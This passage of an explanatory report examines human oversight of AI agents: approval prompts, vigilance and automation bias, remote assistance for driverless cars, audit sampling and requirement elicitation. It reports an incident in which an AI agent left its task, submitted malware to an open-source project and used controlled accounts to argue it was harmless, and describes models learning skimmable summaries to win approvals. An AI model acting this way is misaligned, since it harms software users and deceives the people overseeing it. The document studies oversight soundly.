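| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.19 |
| Details, original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.24 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.30 |

The consequence prompt quotes the user's original instruction and states what the action would do, given the earlier steps. In this case, the action would send the auditor an attachment that contains raw invoice rows. The prompt links each claim to the recorded events behind it, and the user decides whether that is allowed.

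Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two rows isolate the effect of arranging the same facts better, and the evidence for that effect is weak. After adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced approvals of violations by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with either prompt.

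The better prompts also took longer to answer. At the median times in the table, the billing programmer would need about 80 minutes to answer 300 short prompts and about two and three quarter hours to answer 300 consequence prompts. Both carry almost the same information per second of human attention (0.008 and 0.009 bits), so a clearer prompt helps most when it appears less often. In real use, violations would be far rarer than one in two, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk.

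The statements shown to the volunteers were correct by design. In practice, software has to work out the consequence by tracking where each file came from. A confident but wrong statement could mislead a user who would otherwise have looked further. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice such errors.

Other proposals change the user's choice. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether an action can be undone and how, so that permanent actions stand out. Yan suggests that the interface should estimate how many prompts an "ask" rule will cause before someone picks it. Yan also proposes that after repeated approvals, the system could suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. The finding that repeated approvals may come from fatigue weakens the case for this, but suggesting a rule is safer than saving it automatically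 because the user has to confirm it.

Zhong and colleagues go further and remove most prompts. They built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can run `migrate.py` without asking, and the user then sees which files the script created, changed or deleted. YoloFS still prompts the user before sensitive reads, because nobody can undo a password leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In the billing project, the user would review one list of actual changes at the end instead of guessing what many commands would do, but that list could be very long. It would also cover only files, so the user would still have to decide beforehand whether to allow a change to a database on another machine.

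### A refusal that worked

Human review stopped a serious attack in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left the intended task and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's maintainer, who decides which outside contributions to accept, rejected it.

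SC Media reports in *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the proposed change would install malware and warned the maintainer, who closed the request for security reasons.

The maintainer still answered with a single yes or no, but in very different conditions from a coding session. The maintainer had one proposal to consider, not a stream of them, and it came from a stranger. Leaving it unmerged kept the project as it was, while the billing programmer delays their own work with every refusal. A second person also had the time and tools to examine the code.

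Even so, AISI says the margin in several of these cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Two accounts controlled by the agent argued publicly that the change was harmless, and the student began to doubt his judgement. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help analyse it.

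## Why reviewers stop noticing rare errors

The student who helped stop the malicious code in July 2026 had one suspicious proposal to examine. Most overseers see a long run of harmless items with an occasional bad one. People miss the bad ones for at least four reasons: their attention declines during a long watch, they report rare things less readily, they stop taking in repeated warnings, and they follow a machine's recommendation instead of their own judgement.

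### A clock that skips a step

During the Second World War, British radar operators who searched for German submarines from the air missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred steps, and participants had to report each skip.

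*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. A half-hour break restored it completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also helped, but warning them that more signals were likely during a particular period had no effect.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that almost all the studies left out critical details of their conditions, so we can be more confident that a decline occurs than about how large it is.

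The pointer's skip is over in a moment, while an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Mackworth's result therefore applies best to an overseer who watches an agent run and has to interrupt it in time. It is a weaker explanation for what happens over the billing programmer's 300 prompts.

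### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to search displays for a target and varied how many displays contained one. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays had one, and 30% when only 1% did.

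In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into the normal workload of a hospital's breast cancer screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were positive. Specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the normal workload than in the special session. Harder cases can't explain the difference because the images were the same, though readers may also have tried harder in the special session.

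*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove the effect: making people wait before answering, filming them as they searched, and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet. The effect disappeared when participants had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. But it returned in a second experiment that asked them to pick an item and then decide whether it was a target. People seem able to find the most suspicious item and still decline to call it a target.

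### Where a rational reviewer sets the threshold

Signal detection theory measures separately how well people can distinguish two kinds of items and how readily they report one kind. Suppose each command gives the reviewer some impression of danger, x, which averages 0 for harmless commands and d′ for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer refuses any command for which x exceeds a threshold. A larger d′ (the reviewer's sensitivity) means the two kinds are easier to tell apart.

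If p is the share of harmful commands, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (L_refuse/L_miss) ]

L_refuse is the loss from refusing a harmless command, and L_miss is the loss from approving a harmful one. The best threshold rises as harmful commands become rarer. The table shows one reviewer with a d′ of 2 in four situations.

| Harmful commands | L_miss ÷ L_refuse | Best threshold | Catch rate | Harmless commands refused | All commands approved |
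| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 20 | 1.8 | 58% | 3.6% | 96% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 83% |

The reviewer reads commands equally well in every row. In the third row, they examine every command and weigh the risks correctly, and they still approve 96% of them, about the same share as Claude Code users.

The best threshold also depends on whose losses count. A needless refusal delays the programmer now, while the company bears most of the loss if the billing records disappear. A threshold that suits the programmer can therefore be far too high for the company.

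Across experiments, rarity mainly moves the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations (measured by the spread between participants), while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

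The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. A programmer may get similar feedback each time a command they approved runs without breaking anything.

But a raised threshold in the data doesn't prove that people made a rational choice. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who stops looking for part of a watch makes fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a change in threshold and sensitivity. Suppose the reviewer in the last row reads every second prompt and approves the others unread. They now catch 42% of harmful commands and refuse 8% of harmless ones. An analyst who saw only these totals would infer a threshold of 1.4 and a d′ of 1.2, but neither figure describes the reviewer at any moment. *Low prevalence targets are primarily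 missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays.

Researchers have a similar dispute about long watches. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, which found that sensitivity usually declined over time. Critics replied that many participants make almost no false alarms from the start. If their threshold for reporting a signal rises, false alarms can barely fall, so only correct detections drop, and the standard formulas give a lower sensitivity score. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies rejecting every reported loss of sensitivity.

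### Repeated warnings

The habituation that may have affected Anthropic's testers can set in quickly. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a person can read about 60 words in 15 seconds and about 8 in 2 seconds.

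Brain imaging shows a related change. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) examines how the brain's response to a security warning weakens as the warning reappears. The review of security warnings also describes a scanning experiment in which activity in visual areas dropped substantially by the second viewing.

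Reviewers can reasonably spend less time on a message they have already read, and a weaker brain response doesn't by itself mean a worse decision. This becomes dangerous when a new message looks like the old one. The billing programmer may see forty prompts with the same frame, the same buttons and a command beginning with `python3`. If the forty-first differs only in the name of the script, a programmer who looks at it for two seconds may recognise the prompt and miss the change.

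Habituation and the prevalence effect also have different triggers. Reviewers could stop paying attention to warnings that all look alike, even if the warnings are usually right, and could expect few errors even if every prompt looks different. Varying the appearance of prompts might therefore reduce habituation, but it wouldn't change how many errors reviewers expect to find.

### Following the machine's recommendation

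Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The clearest experimental estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

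| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Rarity can't explain this result, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The radiologists could have judged each image for themselves, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was right less than half the time. The experimenters supplied the suggestions instead of using a working AI product, so the study measures how people respond to advice they attribute to a machine, but it can't show how often doctors make such mistakes in practice.

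Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group, so they are weak evidence that experts are immune.

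In the aneurysm study, automation bias led people to see danger where there was none. With a coding agent, it would more often lead reviewers to approve, because the agent usually presents its work as correct. If the billing agent reports that the migration succeeded and all the tests passed, the programmer reads the code expecting it to be correct.

### Skills that fade

A break restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, but it won't help an overseer who no longer knows how to do the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". In the 2026 paper's summary of Bainbridge's irony, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, leaving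 the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most.

They argue that a person who hands a task to an AI agent has fewer occasions to gather evidence, compare explanations and correct mistakes, so these skills weaken, and a beginner may never acquire them. The person also follows the work less closely and finds it harder to understand when something goes wrong. The person then relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

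Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats quick approvals as evidence of success and trains a model on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage even quicker approvals. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is an unreliable sign of correctness.

In signal detection terms, fading skill lowers d′. Moving the threshold can't make up for this, because a reviewer who refuses more commands to catch more harmful ones will also refuse more harmless ones.

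Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is a reasonable hypothesis about agents, but the evidence is much better for over-reliance than for permanent loss of skill. Bainbridge's argument and later research on automation make the general pattern plausible. Experiments such as Dratsch's show over-reliance directly, but a single session can't show that anyone's ability declined. The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on AI and lasting decline includes users' own accounts and an early brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite unlike supervising an agent. They describe the training loop as a potential one and call for research on cognitive decline in real deployments.

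They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Several of the proposed remedies are easy enough to try before anyone settles the question. Overseers can regularly do part of the work without AI, or write down their own view before they see the agent's. Writing down a view first also addresses automation bias, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw the suggestion before they had committed to their own judgment.

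### Telling careful approval from rubber-stamping

An employer can test whether a reviewer's approvals are reliable by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer stops. Many countries require this at airports. Software inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training, as Becker and colleagues explain.

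The catch rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of harmless items that the reviewer refuses. Together they give an estimate of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of harmless items refused)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. If they refused 3% of safe commands, their d′ was about 0.8, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only one safe command in a thousand, their d′ was about 2, the same as the careful reviewer's in the table above, but their threshold for refusing a command was very high. The prompts gave little protection in either case, but the two cases need different remedies.

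Planted errors also change what they measure, because they make errors less rare. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, participants searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. When 50 more displays with targets were added, raising the share to 25%, and participants got feedback on them, they found more of the original targets. This is good for safety, but a catch rate measured with many planted errors may overstate what the same reviewer would catch without them. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their cases over nine months. Such a test is slow because it needs many planted errors. Even with 50 of them and a true catch rate of 70%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 13 percentage points either way.

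The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared among the planted items. If a company plants only file-deleting commands, it may learn little about whether its programmers would notice a leaked password, and may not make them any better at noticing one.

Reading time is a more direct test of rubber-stamping. If a programmer approves a new 60-word prompt in two seconds, they can't have read it. They may have had a sensible reason to skip it, such as a long record of harmless commands, but they still rubber-stamped it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the programmer did read the prompt, because they may have been away from the desk.

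Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay constant, or that don't grow when the agent's work becomes more complicated. They warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse them to judge performance. Reviewers who know they're being timed can also wait before clicking.

### What the law asks of the person who signs

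According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias. Under European data-protection guidance, human involvement in automated decisions about people must likewise be more than a token gesture.

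The requirement to stay alert is hard to meet by instruction alone. Warning Mackworth's participants about a danger period didn't improve their detection, and years of experience didn't stop the radiologists in Dratsch's study from following wrong suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but give little guidance on whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

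A log of 300 approvals is weak evidence of real involvement, because even a token reviewer clicks to approve. Better evidence would be reading times, results on planted errors, and cases in which the reviewer changed the outcome. The reviewer's position matters too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and that the overseer not be someone who benefits when the output is approved, as the billing programmer does.

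## Choosing what the human looks at

A reviewer who glances at every item will miss most of the bad ones. In the same time, the reviewer could examine a few items carefully, if there is a good way to choose them. The system can request human help when it is uncertain, the reviewer can inspect items at random, or a designer can replace many small approvals with fewer, larger decisions. All three save attention, but each leaves some faults that nobody looks at.

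### Questions from driverless cars

Waymo runs one of the largest escalation systems in daily use. Its driverless taxis send questions to people called remote assistants. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these assistants don't monitor any car continuously and can't drive one, and the car decides whether to use their answers.

More detail comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. His office published them in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a maker of driverless trucks. In Waymo's letter, a request works like this:

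1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could proceed with confidence.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that type of question.
3. The assistant reviews the situation and answers, on average within seconds. Meanwhile the car keeps making its own decisions, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the answer arrives.
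4. The car uses or rejects the advice, and the assistant returns to a shared pool.

Some requests only require checking whether the cabin is clean, while others require providing a path around an obstacle. Collisions and other emergencies go to a team of senior assistants.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Requests go to whichever assistant is free, so assistants don't look after particular cars, and some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

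### How many machines one person can help

Researchers who study human–robot teams estimate how many robots one person can supervise with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to understand the robot's situation and help it. If a car drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one person can support NT/IT + 1 = 1,200/30 + 1 = 41 cars.

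These inputs are invented. The real ones aren't public because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's published totals show 70 assistants on duty at any time, or 11,760 hours a week, and about 400,000 rides a week. The average ride therefore can't use more than about 106 seconds of an assistant's time, and probably uses much less, since assistants also spend time waiting for requests.

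Fan-out measures how busy a person is but not how well they answer. If each agent works for ten minutes between approval prompts, the median answering times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues imply that one person could supervise about 38 agents with short descriptions of each action, but only 19 with prompts that state the consequences. Yet people approved more than twice as many violations with the short descriptions, so a company trying to maximise fan-out can increase it by making people careless.

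The formula also assumes that requests arrive evenly. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a blackout in San Francisco during which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. Whatever stalled those cars, a shared event can make many machines need help at once. If 700 cars sent 30-second questions to a pool of 70 assistants at the same moment, the last cars would wait five minutes for an answer. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, takes cars out of service, adds staff or moves sessions to another centre.

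The questions that still need a human change as a system improves. Motional, which also develops robotaxis, reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. A remote assistant who has become good at one common question may later face mostly unfamiliar ones.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on an undivided road like this one.

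The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the next moments from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

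The NTSB published this account in March 2026 as preliminary information that could change, and it hasn't yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. It had not appeared by early December.

The escalation worked as designed until the human answered. The car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent the right question. It would have obeyed the law if it had waited, but the human's one-bit reply made the outcome worse.

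### What "No" left out

The question combined two others, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that it was one with its signals off, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals. The car's correct behaviour depends on which of these the assistant meant. If the assistant couldn't see any signals, the car should keep waiting or ask someone else.

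The question was also about what was in the picture, even though the answer would decide what the car did next. Motional's cars send a proposed plan along with the question, and the assistant can approve it or suggest another. Asking "May I drive past this bus?" might have prompted the assistant to look more closely, because it makes the consequence of a mistake clear.

A bare "No" doesn't show how sure the assistant was either. Suppose the car initially estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. The odds start at 9 to 1, and a "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, which brings them to 0.18 to 1. That leaves a 16% chance that children are boarding, which is far too high for the car to proceed. A second "No" from an independent assistant would reduce the chance to 0.4%, though two people who look at the same unclear image may make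 the same mistake. Waymo hasn't published how its cars weigh an answer.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more plausible when the car has its own evidence that the advice is unsafe, as in Waymo's example of a car that delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. But a car asks whether a bus has active signals because its own evidence is unclear, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

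Markey's report also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. Waymo's median one-way delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds. A delay that short seems unlikely to explain the error, since the bus had its signals on before the car sent its question and still had its stop arms out when the car moved off. However, the NTSB hasn't ruled out delay as a cause.

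### When the system doesn't know it is in doubt

Even a perfect assistant can't correct a mistake that never reaches them. For a system that relies on escalation,

overall catch rate = share of faults that trigger a question × share of those that the person catches

If a system sends 60% of its faults to a person for review and the person catches 80% of those, the overall catch rate is 48%. Training the person to catch every fault it sends would raise the rate only to 60%, because the system was confident about the other 40% and did not send them.

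Lowering the threshold for asking raises the first factor but also sends the reviewer more harmless questions. As earlier sections showed, a reviewer who sees mostly harmless items tends to miss more of the bad ones, so the second factor may fall.

The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. How many of these cars requested help is unclear. According to Koopman, most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a violation. The cameras are useful for oversight because they record a violation whether or not the car's software was uncertain.

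Such an independent record also helps to test a repair. Waymo announced a recall in December 2025 and said a software update had already reached all the affected cars by mid-November. Most of the incidents known to regulators happened after that. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. Waymo replies that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on someone recording the violation and the authorities acting on it.

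### Random samples

An overseer can thoroughly check a random sample of finished work to look for mistakes the system made with high confidence, then use the results to decide whether the rest needs attention. Because the sample is random, a mistake is equally likely to be checked whatever the system's level of confidence.

The companies also use samples to check their human assistants. Tesla told Markey that its senior staff review randomly selected help requests to see whether the assistant took the right action, and that assistants with knowledge gaps leave active duty for coaching. Waymo's team leads also use a sample of past events in monthly coaching sessions. Such audits could catch an assistant who often misreads buses, but only after the car has driven on.

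The chance of finding something is easy to derive. Suppose each item is faulty with probability p, independently of the others. One item is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of items are faulty and the overseer inspects 100 at random, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For a 95% chance, the overseer needs to inspect about 3/p items, where p is the fraction of items that are faulty. The table assumes that inspecting each item takes five minutes.

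| Share of faulty items | Items needed for a 95% chance | Inspection time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

An overseer who inspects 300 items and finds no faults can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%.

A random sample of 300 commands provides nearly the same assurance about 10,000 commands as about ten million, because the total number barely affects the calculation. Sampling therefore suits systems whose output grows faster than the number of people reviewing it.

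All these figures assume that the overseer recognises every fault in the sample. If they catch only a share c of faults, p becomes c × p. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, an overseer would have to review about 2,200 items instead of 299 for a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects 1% of items. Sampling lets the overseer spend longer on each item, which should raise c, but most sampled items will still be sound, so the overseer may come to expect no faults.

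### Common faults and single disasters

Suppose the billing agent misreads dates in 30 of its 300 commands. The programmer draws 30 commands at random and has a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. One is enough to reveal the cause, and the programmer can then correct all 30.

Suppose that one of the 300 commands does harm by deleting the only backup. The same sample has a 10% chance of including it. For a single fault, the chance equals the share of items inspected, so a 95% chance requires reading 285 of the 300 commands. Even then, an audit of finished work would find the deletion only after the backup was gone. A sample can support a claim about how often an error occurs, such as "fewer than 1% of commands misread a date", but it can't rule out a single deletion.

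In large systems, even very rare faults also happen regularly. If one Waymo ride in 10,000 involved a serious mistake, that would be 40 rides a week. An auditor who reviewed 300 random rides each week would have only a 3% chance of seeing one in any given week.

### Sampling by risk

An overseer who knows where faults are likely can look there more often. Suppose 10,000 items contain ten faults, and a risk score marks 500 items as suspicious, including eight of the faulty ones. An overseer with time to inspect 300 items would find 0.3 faults on average by sampling at random from all 10,000. Sampling at random from only the suspicious items would raise the average to 4.8, which is 16 times as many.

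This gain depends on the score's accuracy. If the score were no better than chance, inspecting the suspicious items would find 0.3 faults on average, as before. If the faults tend to look routine, like the command `python3 migrate.py`, all ten may be scored as ordinary, and the overseer would never inspect them. The audit would find nothing week after week, and people would become more confident in the system.

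A safer plan is to use some inspections on the items that look ordinary, for example 200 on the suspicious group and 100 on the rest. If the score is sound, this lowers the average number of faults found from 4.8 to about 3.2, but it also gives the overseer some evidence about the score. That evidence accumulates slowly. If the 100 ordinary items contain no faults, the fault rate among the 9,500 is probably below 3%, which still allows for about 280 faults. If a year of such samples, 5,200 items in all, contained no faults, that upper limit would fall to about 0.06%, provided the system hadn't changed in the meantime.

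The two groups also need different weights in any estimate of total faults. The overseer inspects one in 95 ordinary items, so each fault found there represents about 95 faults in that group. The overseer inspects two in five suspicious items, so each fault found among them represents 2.5. An auditor who adds up the faults found without weighting them will greatly underestimate the risk in the ordinary group.

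### Turning a task into questions

Escalation and sampling both pick items from what the system has already proposed or done. A designer can also have the overseer decide what the result should be before there are thousands of lines to inspect. Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its individual commands.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that does this for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. It starts from one sentence, such as a request for a recipe-sharing platform, and works through these steps:

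1. The system drafts a tree of topics. Five main branches cover the product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. Each branch divides into concrete parts.
2. It goes to the next unresolved part and asks the user closed questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options. "Don't care" and "don't know" are also valid answers.
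3. It condenses the answers into a short statement of preference and adds this to a running record.
4. It revises the rest of the tree in the light of that record, so later questions depend on earlier answers.
5. When no part remains unresolved, it writes the full requirements document, which a coding agent can then follow.

Thirty questions, each with four equally likely answers, would yield 60 bits, about the most that the billing programmer's 300 clicks could carry, but here every bit concerns what the software should do. "Don't know" is also a useful answer, because it keeps a lack of knowledge from being mistaken for a preference. The assistant in Austin may have needed an answer like that.

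### The web-development test

To measure whether the final document matched what the user wanted, Zhou and colleagues had language models write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites. This document served as the user's hidden intention. A language model played a non-expert user who knew the hidden document but opened with only a vague request. Another model scored the final document by the share of individual requirements it met.

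| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree had the best overall score with every model, but the gain varied widely. The headline 54% gain compares 0.554 with 0.359, the weakest result in the table. With Claude, the tree beat a coding tool that asked nothing by only 3.5%, and it did slightly worse than that tool on user experience. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may guess more of a user's wishes without asking.

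The benefit seems to come partly from the form of the questions and partly from the memory of earlier answers. On core functions, closed questions without the tree improved the score by 4.7%, while also using the tree to carry preferences improved it by 11.7%, even with a small model updating the tree.

The improvement carried over to finished websites. When a coding agent built sites from the two kinds of document, an AI judge gave an average score of 0.338 without questions and 0.656 with them. The better sites were therefore still missing about a third of the requirements.

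The simulated user is the weakest part of the evidence. On a set of 272 questions, human annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, and the simulator agreed with them 68% of the time. This is fairly close, but the simulator had a complete description of the user's requirements. Real users often discover their requirements as they go, and a menu can't elicit a preference they haven't formed. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert to work through ten cases from given requirements. The scores rose with the number of questions answered, which is encouraging, but one person's results show little about how much people differ.

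They then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, penalizing it each time the simulated user answered "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the documents, the average score rose from 0.616 to 0.629, and to 0.659 when the reward also included expert-style evaluation of the results. The model also asked fewer questions. One risk is that a model can also avoid the penalty by dropping subjects that bore the user, which might include data backups.

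### What the user never sees

The agent writes the options, so the user has some of the same problems as the voters who could only accept or reject the school board's budget. One published session with the human participant, about a tool that monitors how fast websites load, shows how this can go wrong. The system asked when to send alerts, what counts as slow and which regions to cover, and marked some answers as recommended. The participant replied "recommended" to the first two questions and chose global coverage for the third.

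The hidden requirements also included access for other programs and a command-line tool for technicians. The finished document contained neither, and none of the three questions gave the participant a reason to mention them.

The answers to three questions with three options each can carry at most 4.8 bits of information. A user who always picks the recommended option provides almost none, however many questions there are. This is also rubber-stamping, and it may be harder to notice because a long questionnaire looks like careful consultation.

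Mistakes can also spread through the tree. Suppose the billing programmer misreads an early question and agrees to convert all refunds to a new format. Later questions will be based on that answer, and all the answers will be consistent with each other. Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences may amplify early misunderstandings in this way. Asking about the most important choices again at the end, in different words, would give the user another chance to catch the error.

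The user doesn't see the code either. The method improves the instructions, but someone still has to check whether the program follows them. Zhou and colleagues leave that check to future work and say the method isn't meant for safety-critical uses, which need expert oversight and stronger guarantees.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and stakes

A company can combine these methods by deciding what kind of attention each action gets. Two useful questions are how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The billing project has examples of all four combinations of high or low harm and reversible or irreversible mistakes.

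| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes | Rename a label: let it run and sample later | Send routine notices: approve the whole batch once |
| High stakes | Move invoices into a trial copy: review the result before release | Delete the last backup: ask first and allow time |

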